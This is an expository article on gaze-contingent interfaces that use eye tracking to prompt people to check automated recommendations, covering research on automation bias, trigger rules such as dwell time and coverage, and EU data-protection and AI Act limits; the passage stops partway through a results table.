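# Gaze-contingent interfaces that prompt users to verify automated recommendations

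## Why people stop checking automated advice, and what these interfaces do about it

A gaze-contingent interface changes in real time according to where the user is looking. Some of these interfaces help users check automated recommendations. An eye tracker follows the user's gaze, and software estimates whether the user has inspected the source data, meaning the scan, document or instrument reading that would confirm or contradict the recommendation. If the inspection is inadequate, the interface responds, for example by withholding the accept button or drawing attention to what the user missed.

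These interfaces are meant to reduce overreliance, which is accepting automated advice that is wrong or accepting advice without the checking the situation calls for. Two older terms overlap with this one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Complacency, a term from aviation research, is the failure to monitor an automated system adequately. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on both, treats them as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. The evidence on why people stop checking comes mainly from experiments in simulated flight, medicine and programming that did not use gaze-contingent interfaces.

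### Why checking declines

The first experimental evidence of complacency came from a flight simulation on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. In one condition, the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a low or a high level, and in the other it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants caught far fewer of the malfunctions the routine missed when its reliability was constant. When monitoring was their only task, they caught these malfunctions very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

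Reliability and competing work therefore act together. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to the operator's manual tasks. Consistent with this, eye-tracking studies in its review found that operators who missed automation errors had looked less at the part of the screen that displayed the automated process. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites several further experiments in which people made fewer eye movements to the raw information when automation was running than when they controlled the system manually. These findings are the main reason to think that gaze could reveal a lapse in checking. However, two attempts to cure complacency by moving the monitoring display to the centre of the screen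 failed, so designers should not assume that people will attend to evidence just because it is in front of them.

People don't necessarily use the attention that automation frees for other work, either. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study in which pilots thought more about unrelated matters at higher levels of automation, when they were not interacting with the system. Even a trivial problem can draw attention away from the automation. The crew of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 became absorbed in a faulty cockpit light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending into the ground.

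People also tend to check less after long experience with a reliable system. An operator whose equipment fails once in ten million hours will probably never see it fail, and tends to underestimate the chance that it will. Something similar may be happening with AI agents that write software. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve all of its actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and users grant it more autonomy as they gain experience. The 20 percent figure covers only permission and doesn't measure how many mistakes users missed.

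*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On the mammograms with wrong suggestions, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Because every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment does not show how much of the drop came from that early record. According to the 2010 review, practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. If that is right, designers have a reason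 to change the interface instead of relying on the person alone.

### When skipping a check makes sense

Checking takes time, and an aid that needed checking every time would save little of it. Suppose an aid is wrong once in 200 cases, a check takes 30 seconds and always exposes the error, and a wrong acceptance takes an hour to repair. Each check then saves an expected 18 seconds (an hour divided by 200), which is less time than it takes, so skipping it is sensible. If the repair takes ten hours, the expected saving rises to three minutes and checking is worthwhile. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that paying less attention to a highly reliable aid may be rational, even though it delays or prevents the discovery of the aid's errors.

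Complacency is difficult to define, which is a problem for any gaze-contingent interface. Some researchers infer it only when an operator has missed an error, which is circular because complacency is supposed to explain missed errors. Others compare how often the operator looks with an optimal rate of looking. An interface that has to act before the user accepts a recommendation can use only the second method, because nobody knows yet whether the recommendation is wrong.

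In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises, people labelling data with AI help were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Participants with a more favourable attitude toward AI also made fewer corrections.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without careful evaluation. How closely they checked depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Under time pressure they cared about finishing, and on low-stakes work they saw little reason to verify. One described checking at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some had stopped checking deliberately, while others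 noticed only afterwards that they had stopped, for example when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

The same researchers then tested whether people notice when they need to check more closely. Thirty-six participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes contained a silent defect, meaning an error that the automatic tests did not catch. Although the instructions warned that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code, participants fixed the silent defect in only 28 of the 71 tasks that contained one. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

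In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the compulsory check, but much of this extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to review its own code. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds, and rerunning the example might not expose it. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero. In 35 tasks, participants ran targeted checks like this and produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they did not understand the evidence.

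Participants seemed to check more carefully after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after visibly broken code, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the speed of the decline is uncertain, but its direction agrees with the older work on reliable aids. General gaze measures in this experiment, such as the rate of fixations, did not reliably separate caught defects from missed ones, which is discouraging for gaze-contingent interfaces.

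### Commission errors and omission errors

Overreliance leads to commission errors, in which people act on a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the automation did not point it out.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) found both omission and commission errors. They gave 120 medical students nine patient scenarios, each with a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios the software raised correct alerts. In others it raised none, and the students knew it was switched off. In the rest it raised no alert about the dangerous medicine and a false alert about a safe one. Students made an omission error if they prescribed the dangerous medicine, and a commission error if they withheld the safe one because of the false alert.

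| Software support | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the omissions that students made without help (first column), which is why nobody proposes removing such aids. When the alerts were wrong, students did worse than with no help, even though they had access to a drug reference and the researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally incorrect and that they should always double-check.

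Lyell and colleagues also interrupted some scenarios and added more patient information to others, but neither change affected the rate of either error. Apart from the interruptions, the students' only task was prescribing. People can therefore over-rely on automation without competing tasks, even though such tasks were decisive in the 1993 flight simulation. Competing tasks may matter more when people monitor a gauge for rare failures than when they judge a specific piece of advice.

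The two errors call for prompts at different times. When a false alert leads the user to agree to drop the medicine, the interface can check at that point whether the user has consulted the reference. A missing alert gives the user nothing to respond to, so the designer has to pick another time for the check, such as when the user signs the prescription. The designer also has to decide which evidence the user should have seen by then, because the automation hasn't flagged the problem.

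### How an eye tracker records inspection

Most screen-mounted eye trackers shine near-infrared light at the face and film the eyes. The light reflects off the cornea, and the position of the pupil relative to that reflection changes as the eye turns. During calibration, the user looks at dots in known places so that the software can calculate how to convert eye positions into points on the screen. Head-worn trackers have the cameras in a pair of glasses.

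An eye tracker produces a stream of estimated gaze points, often 60 or more a second. Software groups them into fixations, which are pauses of the eye on one spot, typically lasting a few tenths of a second. Between fixations the eye jumps quickly and takes in little detail. To connect fixations with content, the designer marks out areas of interest in advance, for instance one around the AI's suggestion and another around the laboratory results. Dwell time is the total time the eyes spend in an area of interest. If a doctor's gaze rests on the laboratory results for 0.3 seconds, leaves, and returns for 0.5 seconds, the dwell time is 0.8 seconds. Dwell time does not measure what the doctor understood.

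### The loop these interfaces share

*Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) describes systems that estimate an operator's mental state from behaviour or bodily signals and then adapt the interaction. Interfaces that prompt verification apply the same approach to the narrower question of whether the user has inspected the source data behind a recommendation. They work in four steps, illustrated here with an imagined version of the prescribing software.

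1. **Measure gaze.** The tracker records fixations on the alert, the patient's history and the entry in the drug reference.
2. **Compare it with a standard of inspection.** The standard might require at least one second of dwell time on the drug reference before the user accepts the alert. The rule or model that makes this comparison is the trigger.
3. **Respond.** If the doctor moves to accept after reading only the alert, the interface intervenes.
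4. **Observe what the user does next.** The doctor may open the reference and read it, dismiss the intervention, or glance at the right spot just long enough to satisfy the rule.

The interface can needlessly interrupt a doctor who has already inspected the evidence enough, or who knows the drug well enough to need only a glance. It can also fail to prompt a doctor who hasn't inspected the evidence enough.

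At the third step, the interface can respond in four ways. It can delay acceptance, most strictly with an acceptance gate, which keeps the accept button inactive until the tracker has detected the required inspection. It can highlight neglected evidence, for example with a coloured border around the drug reference. It can prompt the user, in words or sound, to look at something or confirm a judgement. It can also change the level of automation, for example by stopping filling in the prescription and handing the decision back to the doctor.

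Hinss and colleagues class the last of these as adaptive automation because it changes the division of work, whereas adaptive interfaces change only the presentation. They prefer automatic adaptation to the simpler option of letting users switch the support on when they feel they need it, since that option assumes people can judge their own mental state accurately. The programming experiment partly supports this preference. Participants' confidence hardly differed between caught and missed defects, so users who asked for help only when unsure would often not have asked. Yet participants rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they caught the defect (4.14 out of 5 on average) than on tasks where they missed it (3.49). People seem to have some sense of how thoroughly they have checked, so an interface could ask them about it as well as tracking their gaze.

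## Deciding whether eye tracking is the right tool

An interface can estimate whether someone has checked a recommendation without tracking their eyes. Software can log clicks that open a source document, how far the user scrolls and how long a page stays on screen. This logging costs almost nothing and needs no camera. Eye tracking requires equipment, calibration and a sensitive record of each user, so it is worth using only if it reveals something the logs don't.

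### What gaze adds to clicks and timers

Suppose an AI system recommends paying an insurance claim, and the claims handler should check the recommendation against a four-page medical report. If the report opens in its own window, a click log shows whether the handler opened it, and scrolling shows which pages appeared on screen. Time on page gives only an upper limit on reading time, because the clock keeps running while the handler answers the phone. But if the recommendation and the report sit side by side on one screen, the handler can decide without clicking or scrolling. The log looks the same whether the handler read the report or ignored it, but the gaze record would differ.

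Gaze is also available before the decision. Most studies of reliance on AI use questionnaires or count how often people agree with the AI, and both come too late to prevent a mistake. Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, propose gaze as a real-time alternative for this reason. Clicks and scrolling are available before the decision too, but they record little of what the user looks at. Hiding the report behind a button would produce a click, but unlike eye tracking, it would add an extra action to every case, and it might lead some people to skip the report.

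Eye tracking takes some effort to set up. Tsai, Kim and colleagues, in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (2025), tracked 30 pharmacists through their own webcams. Each pharmacist had to measure the distance from their face to the screen, calibrate the tracker and stay in the same position, or the software made them recalibrate. The researchers excluded people who needed bifocals or had certain eye conditions. Cao and Huang used a dedicated tracker under the screen and still dropped 5 of their 42 participants because they moved too much for it to follow their eyes. An interface that treats lost data as a failure to look will produce false triggers, prompting users who have already inspected the evidence. These users need another way to confirm that they checked it.

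### Looking without seeing, and seeing without looking

People can look straight at something and fail to take it in, and they can notice something without looking at it directly.

In *Beyond the Gaze* (2025), Li, Li and colleagues compared gaze with key presses for 421 alerts in an air traffic control simulation. Thirty-eight people with simulator training guided 17 arriving aircraft for 40 minutes. At random moments an aircraft's label turned red for five seconds, and participants had to press a key when they noticed it.

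| | Pressed the key | Did not press |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the alert | 291 | 21 |
| Did not look at the alert | 57 | 52 |

An interface that prompted participants whenever they had not looked at an alert would have prompted them 109 times. About half of those prompts (57) would have been false triggers, because the participant had noticed the alert anyway. The other 52 would have covered most of the 73 alerts that got no response. The remaining 21 would have been missed triggers, because the participant had looked at the alert, although some may have seen it and been too busy to press the key.

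These proportions won't carry over to most office or hospital work. The researchers had told participants to watch for alerts out of the corner of their eye, and a label that turns red is easy to notice that way. Reading a number or a sentence requires central vision, which covers only about two degrees, or roughly two centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. If a doctor's gaze never came near a laboratory value while it was on screen, they almost certainly did not read it there. Gaze is therefore better at showing that someone did not read a piece of evidence than at showing that they understood it. People who learn how the trigger works may also glance at the evidence just to satisfy it.

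Users who don't look at the source data may already remember it. A doctor who read the laboratory results before the AI's suggestion appeared has little reason to look at them again. If the interface counts only looks made after the suggestion appears, it will treat this doctor as careless, so it should start counting when the source data first becomes visible. It will still miss results that the doctor read that morning on another computer.

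### What a long look at the advice means

Cao and Huang used a spatial puzzle to test whether the time people spend looking at an AI's suggestion measures how much they rely on it. Participants saw a picture of a structure of 15 coloured cubes and had to work out how it would look from above or below, colouring squares in a four-by-four grid to show their answer. After they had coloured four squares, an AI suggestion for the whole grid appeared beside their own. The suggestion was always right for some participants, had a small error in four of the ten rounds for others, and had serious errors in every round for the rest.

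Among the 35 participants analysed, the correlation between agreement with the AI and the share of gaze on its suggestion was 0.19 on both the easy and the hard version of the puzzle. The researchers describe this as strong, but gaze accounted for about 4% of the variation in agreement. They also treated several rounds from each person as independent, so the link is less certain than it appears. Gaze correlated somewhat more closely with how much participants said they had relied on the AI (0.30 and 0.37) and had no detectable relation to how much they said they trusted it.

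The quality of the AI's suggestions had no detectable effect on how long people looked at them, but it had a large effect on people's answers. Their final answers matched 98% of the squares in the faultless suggestions and 55% in the badly wrong ones. Participants' descriptions of their strategies may explain this. Of the 24 who mentioned the AI, 18 said they had solved the puzzle themselves and then compared answers. They were looking at the suggestion to check their work, which is close to the opposite of overreliance, and a prompt triggered by long looks at the advice would interrupt them.

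Experts also looked more at dangerous advice than at safe advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) had 19 intensive care physicians wear eye-tracking glasses in a hospital simulation suite. Each physician assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a paper chart and a vital signs monitor. For each patient, the physician chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw the AI's recommended doses on a screen with four kinds of explanation, and then confirmed or changed the prescription. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were deliberately extreme.

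Physicians made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations in the unsafe cases and 75 in the safe ones, a difference too small to establish with so few physicians. The explanations were identical in the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so studying them longer would not necessarily have exposed the error.

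Nagendran and colleagues then compared fixations with the AI's influence on each dose, which they calculated as

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose).

If a physician first chose 100 ml of fluid an hour, saw a recommendation of 300 and settled on 150, the influence would be 0.25. The number of fixations had no clear relation to influence for either drug, whether the advice was safe or unsafe. With 19 physicians, the experiment could have missed a modest relation. Still, the results give designers no basis for treating attention to the advice as acceptance of it, or for making doctors look at an explanation before they proceed. The researchers conclude that eye tracking isn't ready to drive adaptive systems of this kind until someone finds more robust patterns.

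### How AI advice changes looks at the evidence

The source data is a better target, but how long users look at it also depends on whether the advice is right. In the webcam experiment, each pharmacist compared 200 photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images, half of them with AI help. They looked at the photograph of the bottle for a median of 0.81 seconds when the AI's advice was right and 1.30 seconds when it was wrong. Requiring them to look at the photograph for one second would therefore have delayed more than half of the cases in which the AI was right.

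The longer looks suggest that many pharmacists noticed a conflict and investigated it. However, Tsai and colleagues added errors so that the AI was right only 79% of the time, whereas the underlying model was right in more than 98% of cases. Pharmacists who rarely encountered an error might look less carefully.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, directly tested whether gaze means the same thing with and without AI advice. Their 54 participants, mostly women under 25, each judged 12 claims as true or false after reading a passage of evidence. Four claims came without advice, four with correct AI advice and four with incorrect advice of similar length and format. Participants looked at the evidence less often with correct advice than with either no advice or incorrect advice.

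Looking less did not lead to worse decisions. Participants were right 78% of the time without advice, 77% with correct advice and 82% with incorrect advice, and these differences were not statistically significant. Advice made them more confident, whether or not it was correct. Since wrong advice did not lower accuracy, the experiment contained little overreliance for an eye tracker to detect. Half the advice was wrong, which may have kept participants alert.

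The researchers also trained models to predict from gaze and pupil size whether each decision would be correct. Most of the models were right about 79% of the time, but always predicting "correct" would have done equally well, because participants' decisions were correct about 79% of the time. The paper nonetheless presents the models' accuracy as robust information about correctness. The area under the curve (AUC) is more informative. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen correct decision a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect, and these models scored between 0.49 and 0.62.

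Sun and colleagues recommend that models of gaze take account of the AI's involvement, including whether its advice is correct. An interface can detect whether advice is on screen but not whether the advice is correct. If it could detect incorrect advice, eye tracking would be unnecessary. Designers can instead base the standard of inspection on people working with AI advice, since a standard based on unaided work would produce false triggers. The trigger should also depend on specific evidence, such as one laboratory value, because general measures of eye movement did no better here than in the programming experiment. Models that classify reliance from gaze have the same difficulty.

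### What a gaze record can reveal about a worker

Continuous eye tracking records far more than whether someone looked at a document. Cao and Huang note that pupil size, eyelid closure and the pattern of eye movements are related to mental workload, and suggest using them to adjust how much information an AI presents. Sun and colleagues tried to predict whether participants would report high or low mental effort. From eye data alone, their models were right in at most about two-thirds of cases. That is poor evidence about any one person, but an employer might use it anyway. Sun and colleagues also point out that reading speed, fixation style and pupil responses are stable personal habits that models can learn. Removing a worker's name from a gaze record may therefore not make it anonymous.

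Nagendran and colleagues wanted to personalise decision aids, so they looked for gaze patterns that would identify physicians who prescribed differently from their peers or rarely followed AI advice. They found no strong pattern. A hospital manager could use the same analysis to rank staff. Eye-tracking glasses also film whatever the wearer sees, including patients and colleagues who never agreed to take part.

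### EU law on gaze recording at work

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to gaze records that relate to an identifiable person, such as those from a workstation with a personal login. An employer needs a legal basis for collecting them. Consent is usually a weak basis at work because it must be freely given, and employees may fear the consequences of refusing. An employer who relies on legitimate interest instead must show that the tracking is necessary and proportionate, which is difficult if a click log would be enough. The regulation also requires employers to collect no more data than they need for their stated purpose. An interface can help by processing gaze on the user's own machine, deleting the video and raw gaze points within seconds, and storing only whether the trigger fired.

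The EU's AI Act adds a ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education, which has applied since 2 February 2025. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that the ban binds both employers who use such systems and companies that sell them, and that it covers virtual workplaces. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but a designer shouldn't assume that preventing ordinary mistakes counts as safety.

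Whether the ban covers a gaze trigger depends on what the system infers. According to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), the Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that, under the European Commission's guidelines, detecting a smile is not emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is. The guidelines also permit software that tracks exam candidates' gaze to catch cheating, provided it does not also detect emotions such as anxiety.

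By that reasoning, an employer may record that a doctor's gaze rested on the laboratory results for 0.8 seconds, but labelling the doctor bored or anxious would fall under the ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers inferences about attention. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists an AI system that monitors the attention of students or teachers as an example of what is banned. A trigger that uses only gaze locations and times is therefore legally safer than one that gives each worker an attention score.

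Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the systems' output. An interface that prompts verification could help meet this duty, although the article does not require eye tracking. The interface could itself become high-risk if an employer used its records to evaluate staff, because the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI tools for managing workers in that category.

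These high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education | 2 February 2025 |
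| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as managing workers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as surgical robots | 2 August 2028 |

### When a click log or a fixed step is enough

Eye tracking makes most sense when the recommendation and the evidence are on screen together, the evidence is in a distinct place, and the user has to look directly at it to read it. Errors should also be serious enough to justify the equipment and the intrusion, and decisions frequent enough that an extra step in each would be a burden. If any of these conditions isn't met, a simpler method will often be enough.

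- **People skip the source altogether.** If the source opens in its own window and most careless acceptances happen without anyone opening it, a click log will find them. A designer can learn this from existing logs before buying a tracker.
- **Every case deserves the same check.** If a pharmacist must always confirm the strength of a drug, the interface can ask for the number printed on the bottle. Typing it shows that the pharmacist obtained the value, which a fixation cannot show.
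- **The user has to produce the evidence.** No amount of looking at the screen would replace a targeted test like the refund check in the programming experiment, but software can log whether someone ran it.
- **The user must respond to each alert.** In the air traffic simulation, the absence of a key press identified all 73 unanswered alerts without an eye tracker. Gaze would be worth adding only if it gave a useful warning before the time to respond ran out.
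- **The evidence is often seen elsewhere.** When people read the source on paper, on another computer or in a meeting, the tracker has no record of it. A short question about what the source says works wherever they read it.

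## Defining insufficient inspection

Designers using eye tracking must determine how much inspection is too little. The usual measures of reliance don't help before the user makes a decision, because they depend on knowing the right answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which surveys these measures, describes a traditional view in which following incorrect advice is overreliance and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. A newer approach measures how often users switch to correct advice after a wrong first answer, and how often they keep a right first answer when the advice is wrong.

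Correct decisions are also weak evidence that the user checked the recommendations. A clinician who accepts ten correct recommendations without reading anything still makes ten correct decisions. A gaze rule therefore has to define sufficient inspection by what the user looked at. It can set a minimum dwell time on one area, require looks at several areas, limit the time since the last look at a changing value, or compare the user's scan pattern with an expert's. A designer can also train a model to classify reliance from recorded gaze. Most of the evidence on these options comes from drone monitoring, air traffic control, colonoscopy and laboratory tasks. The dosing example below is invented.

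### A dose recommendation and two rules

Suppose an automated system recommends 80 mg of enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, every 12 hours for a patient with a blood clot. The usual treatment dose is 1 mg per kilogram of body weight every 12 hours, and this patient weighs 80 kg. But the kidneys clear the drug, so if the patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 ml per minute, the patient should receive that dose only once a day. Some other drugs also raise the risk of bleeding.

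The screen shows the patient's weight, kidney function and current drugs in three separate areas beside the recommendation. The latest creatinine clearance is 24, but the system calculated the dose from an old result of 65. The tracker records this log, in which each row combines consecutive fixations on the same area:

| Seconds since the recommendation appeared | Area of interest | Dwell time (seconds) |
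|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Recommendation | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | Weight | 0.6 |
| 1.6 | Current drugs | 1.2 |
| 2.9 | Weight | 0.4 |
| 3.5 | Clinician clicks "accept" | |

A dwell rule might treat the three areas as one block of patient data and require at least 2 seconds on it. The clinician spent 0.6 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 2.2 seconds there, so the inspection counts as sufficient and the interface shows no prompt.

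A coverage rule might instead require at least 0.2 seconds on each area. The clinician spent 1.0 second on weight, 1.2 seconds on current drugs and none on kidney function. The inspection is insufficient by this rule, and the interface responds before the patient receives twice the correct daily dose.

A user can also pass the coverage rule but fail the dwell rule. A specialist who glances at each of the three areas for 0.3 seconds covers them all, but the total dwell time of 0.9 seconds is too short. If the specialist read all three values correctly, the dwell rule has produced a false trigger.

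### Minimum dwell time on one area

A dwell rule needs only one area and a minimum viewing time, and designers can explain it to users in a sentence. It also works with an imprecise eye tracker, because the area can be large. It suits evidence that is a single object, such as a photograph of a filled medicine bottle.

The weakness of a minimum dwell time is that the time needed to check something depends on what it is. Some tested systems require three seconds, which is far more than most people need to read one number and far too little for a page of text. Long looks can also be a sign of difficulty. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) found that longer and more frequent fixations on critical areas went with worse performance in a simulated drone mission. This doesn't show that looking longer caused the poor performance, since people who are struggling may look longer,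 but it is evidence against treating more dwell time as better checking.

A user may look at a region because something on the screen caught their eye. In colonoscopy, computer-aided detection software prompts the endoscopist by marking possible growths on the live video, and some prompts are false. *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy* (2026) reports that 533 of 817 false prompts recorded in real time attracted the endoscopist's gaze. In the episodes that researchers could measure in full, the prompt held attention for a median of 1.1 seconds, although the median prompt was on screen for only 0.27 seconds. A rule requiring one second on the marked region would count many of these episodes as inspection. Some probably were, because an endoscopist needs time to decide that a prompt is false, but dwell time can't distinguish that judgement from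 distraction.

Designers can define insufficient inspection by the pattern of eye movements as well as total viewing time. *Gaze-based Human-Robot Interaction System for Infrastructure Inspections* (2024) describes a headset for experts who look for structural defects. Its software uses fixations and the jumps between them to sort attention into scanning, focusing and inspecting. Once the expert's gaze meets the criteria for inspecting, the system collects fixations, estimates the defect's properties and works out where a drone should go to photograph it. The criteria filter out stray looks, but the paper acknowledges that intentional and unintentional eye movements are still hard to distinguish during the inspecting stage.

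### Coverage of several required areas

A coverage rule fits decisions that depend on several separate facts, such as choosing the dose. It identifies what the user missed, so the interface can point to the kidney result instead of telling the clinician to look more carefully.

The areas have to be far enough apart for the tracker to distinguish them. If weight and kidney function occupy adjacent lines of small text, a tracker with an error of a centimetre may record a look at one as a look at the other. The designer then has to space them out or accept a less specific rule.

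The minimum time for each area should also reflect its content. One fixation may be enough for a number such as 24, but not for a list of 12 drugs. The designer can require more time on the list, or divide it into rows and require a look at each row containing a drug that interacts with enoxaparin. Each added area makes a false trigger more likely, because the tracker may miss a look at that area.

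A more serious limitation is that people can look at every required area and still miss the problem. *Vigilant Air Traffic Control* describes a simulation in which 26 participants failed to detect warnings in three ways. They didn't look at the warning in 108 cases, looked but failed to see it in 109, and misinterpreted it in 95. A coverage rule would identify only the cases where they didn't look, about a third of the failures. These numbers may reflect how the researchers produced and labelled the failures, so the proportion could differ in real control towers.

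The researchers also trained models to recognise the type of failure from eye movements, and the best was right 74% of the time across four categories. That is encouraging because each type of failure needs a different remedy. Highlighting a warning might help someone who hasn't looked at it, but it would do little for someone who has read but misunderstood it.

### Time since the last look at a changing value

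A coverage rule treats a look as valid indefinitely. Suppose the clinician reads a creatinine clearance of 65 at 9:00, the laboratory posts a new result of 24 at 9:20, and the clinician accepts the dose at 9:25. The tracker has recorded a look at the kidney area of the screen, but the clinician has seen only the old result.

For results that arrive occasionally, the software can store the time of each change and count only looks made after it. If a kidney result changes at 9:20, the user needs to look at that area again, but an earlier look at the unchanged weight still counts. This requires reliable change times, which hospital software often records.

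Instrument readings and drone positions change constantly, so if every change invalidated the user's last look, the user could never catch up. The rule can instead set a maximum age for the last look, such as 20 seconds for battery level and 5 seconds for the distance to another aircraft. The user must be able to meet all the limits together. If an operator monitors five drones with six values each, and each look takes half a second, one full round takes 15 seconds. A 10-second limit on every value would therefore trigger prompts however hard the operator worked. Limits should depend on how fast a value can become dangerous, and the software can relax them for values that haven't changed.

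An age limit suits continuous monitoring because it doesn't need a recommendation to trigger it, so it can help with omission errors. However, it shows only that the operator looked recently. An operator may glance at a falling battery level every few seconds without noticing the drop.

### Comparison with the scan patterns of experts

Experts may check evidence in ways a designer wouldn't think to write down, such as returning to the kidney result after reading the drug list. The designer can instead record experts doing the task well and measure how far each user's checking departs from theirs.

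One common measure represents the order of looks as a string of letters and counts the edits needed to turn one string into another. Here R stands for the recommendation, W for weight, K for kidney function and D for current drugs. If an expert's pattern is RWKD and the clinician's is RWDW, as in the log, the distance is two edits, removing K and adding W at the end. A second clinician who looks in the order RKDW is also two edits from the expert, because moving W to the end takes one deletion and one insertion. The measure therefore gives the same distance to the second clinician, who looked at everything, as to the first, who never looked at the kidney result. The designer could ignore the order, but the comparison would then be little more than a coverage rule.

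Gaze patterns also vary between experts, and from case to case for the same expert. The intensive care experiment described earlier found no strong gaze pattern that identified physicians who prescribed differently from their peers. Expert recordings are probably more useful for choosing the required areas and realistic minimum times than for judging each user's path.

### RelEYEance: classifying reliance from verification

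Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RelEYEance*, trained a model for AI-assisted drone monitoring, where the AI suggests alarms and the operator must respond quickly. They define appropriate reliance as a suitable balance between deciding fast and verifying the AI's suggestions, and argue that judging reliance only by task outcomes can overlook whether the user properly verified the alarm.

The model's inputs are gaze patterns related to verification. Suppose the AI warns that a drone is losing height. If the operator confirms the alarm without looking at the drone's altitude, the lack of a check points to overreliance, even if the alarm is correct. If the operator looks at the altitude, sees that it is falling and then confirms, the check is appropriate. An operator who keeps rechecking the altitude after it has settled the question, or searches every other drone before responding, is relying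 on the AI too little. A minimum dwell rule would count this as sufficient inspection, but in a time-critical task it can be as harmful as checking too little.

Wu and colleagues collected eye-tracking data from the monitoring task and found that verification patterns distinguished overreliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance. The patterns also influenced task performance, which gives the categories some independent support. A definition based only on gaze would be circular, because the model would just detect a pattern that the researchers had decided to call overreliance.

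In a second user study, the model reliably detected both overreliance and under-reliance while people were working. The paper proposes using the model's output to issue intervention messages. The study therefore supports the detection step of a gaze-contingent interface, but it doesn't establish whether operators would make better decisions after receiving the messages. The model would need to be retrained for the dose example, where the clinician has more time and the evidence is mostly static text and numbers.

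### Predicting reliance before the decision

RelEYEance classifies how people verify an alarm. In *Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance*, Cao, Ke and colleagues (2023) reanalysed 347 trials from the 35 participants in Cao and Huang's cube puzzle study to try to predict how closely people's final answers would match the AI's suggestion.

The researchers built a separate linear regression model for each tenth of a trial's duration. Each model could use gaze recorded up to that point, including dwell times and shifts between the puzzle, the participant's answer and the AI's suggestion. It could also use the puzzle's difficulty, the time taken and the participant's familiarity with AI. From halfway onward, the models also included initial agreement, meaning how many of the squares already coloured matched the AI's suggestion.

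The outcome was the share of the 16 squares in the final answer that matched the suggestion. The researchers reported the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual shares. Taking its square root and multiplying by 16 turns it into a typical error in squares. These are the results for nine participants whom the models had not been trained on:

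| Point in the trial | Mean squared error | Typical error (squares out of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.061 | 4.0 |
| 40% of the time | 0.049 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 0.031 | 2.8 |
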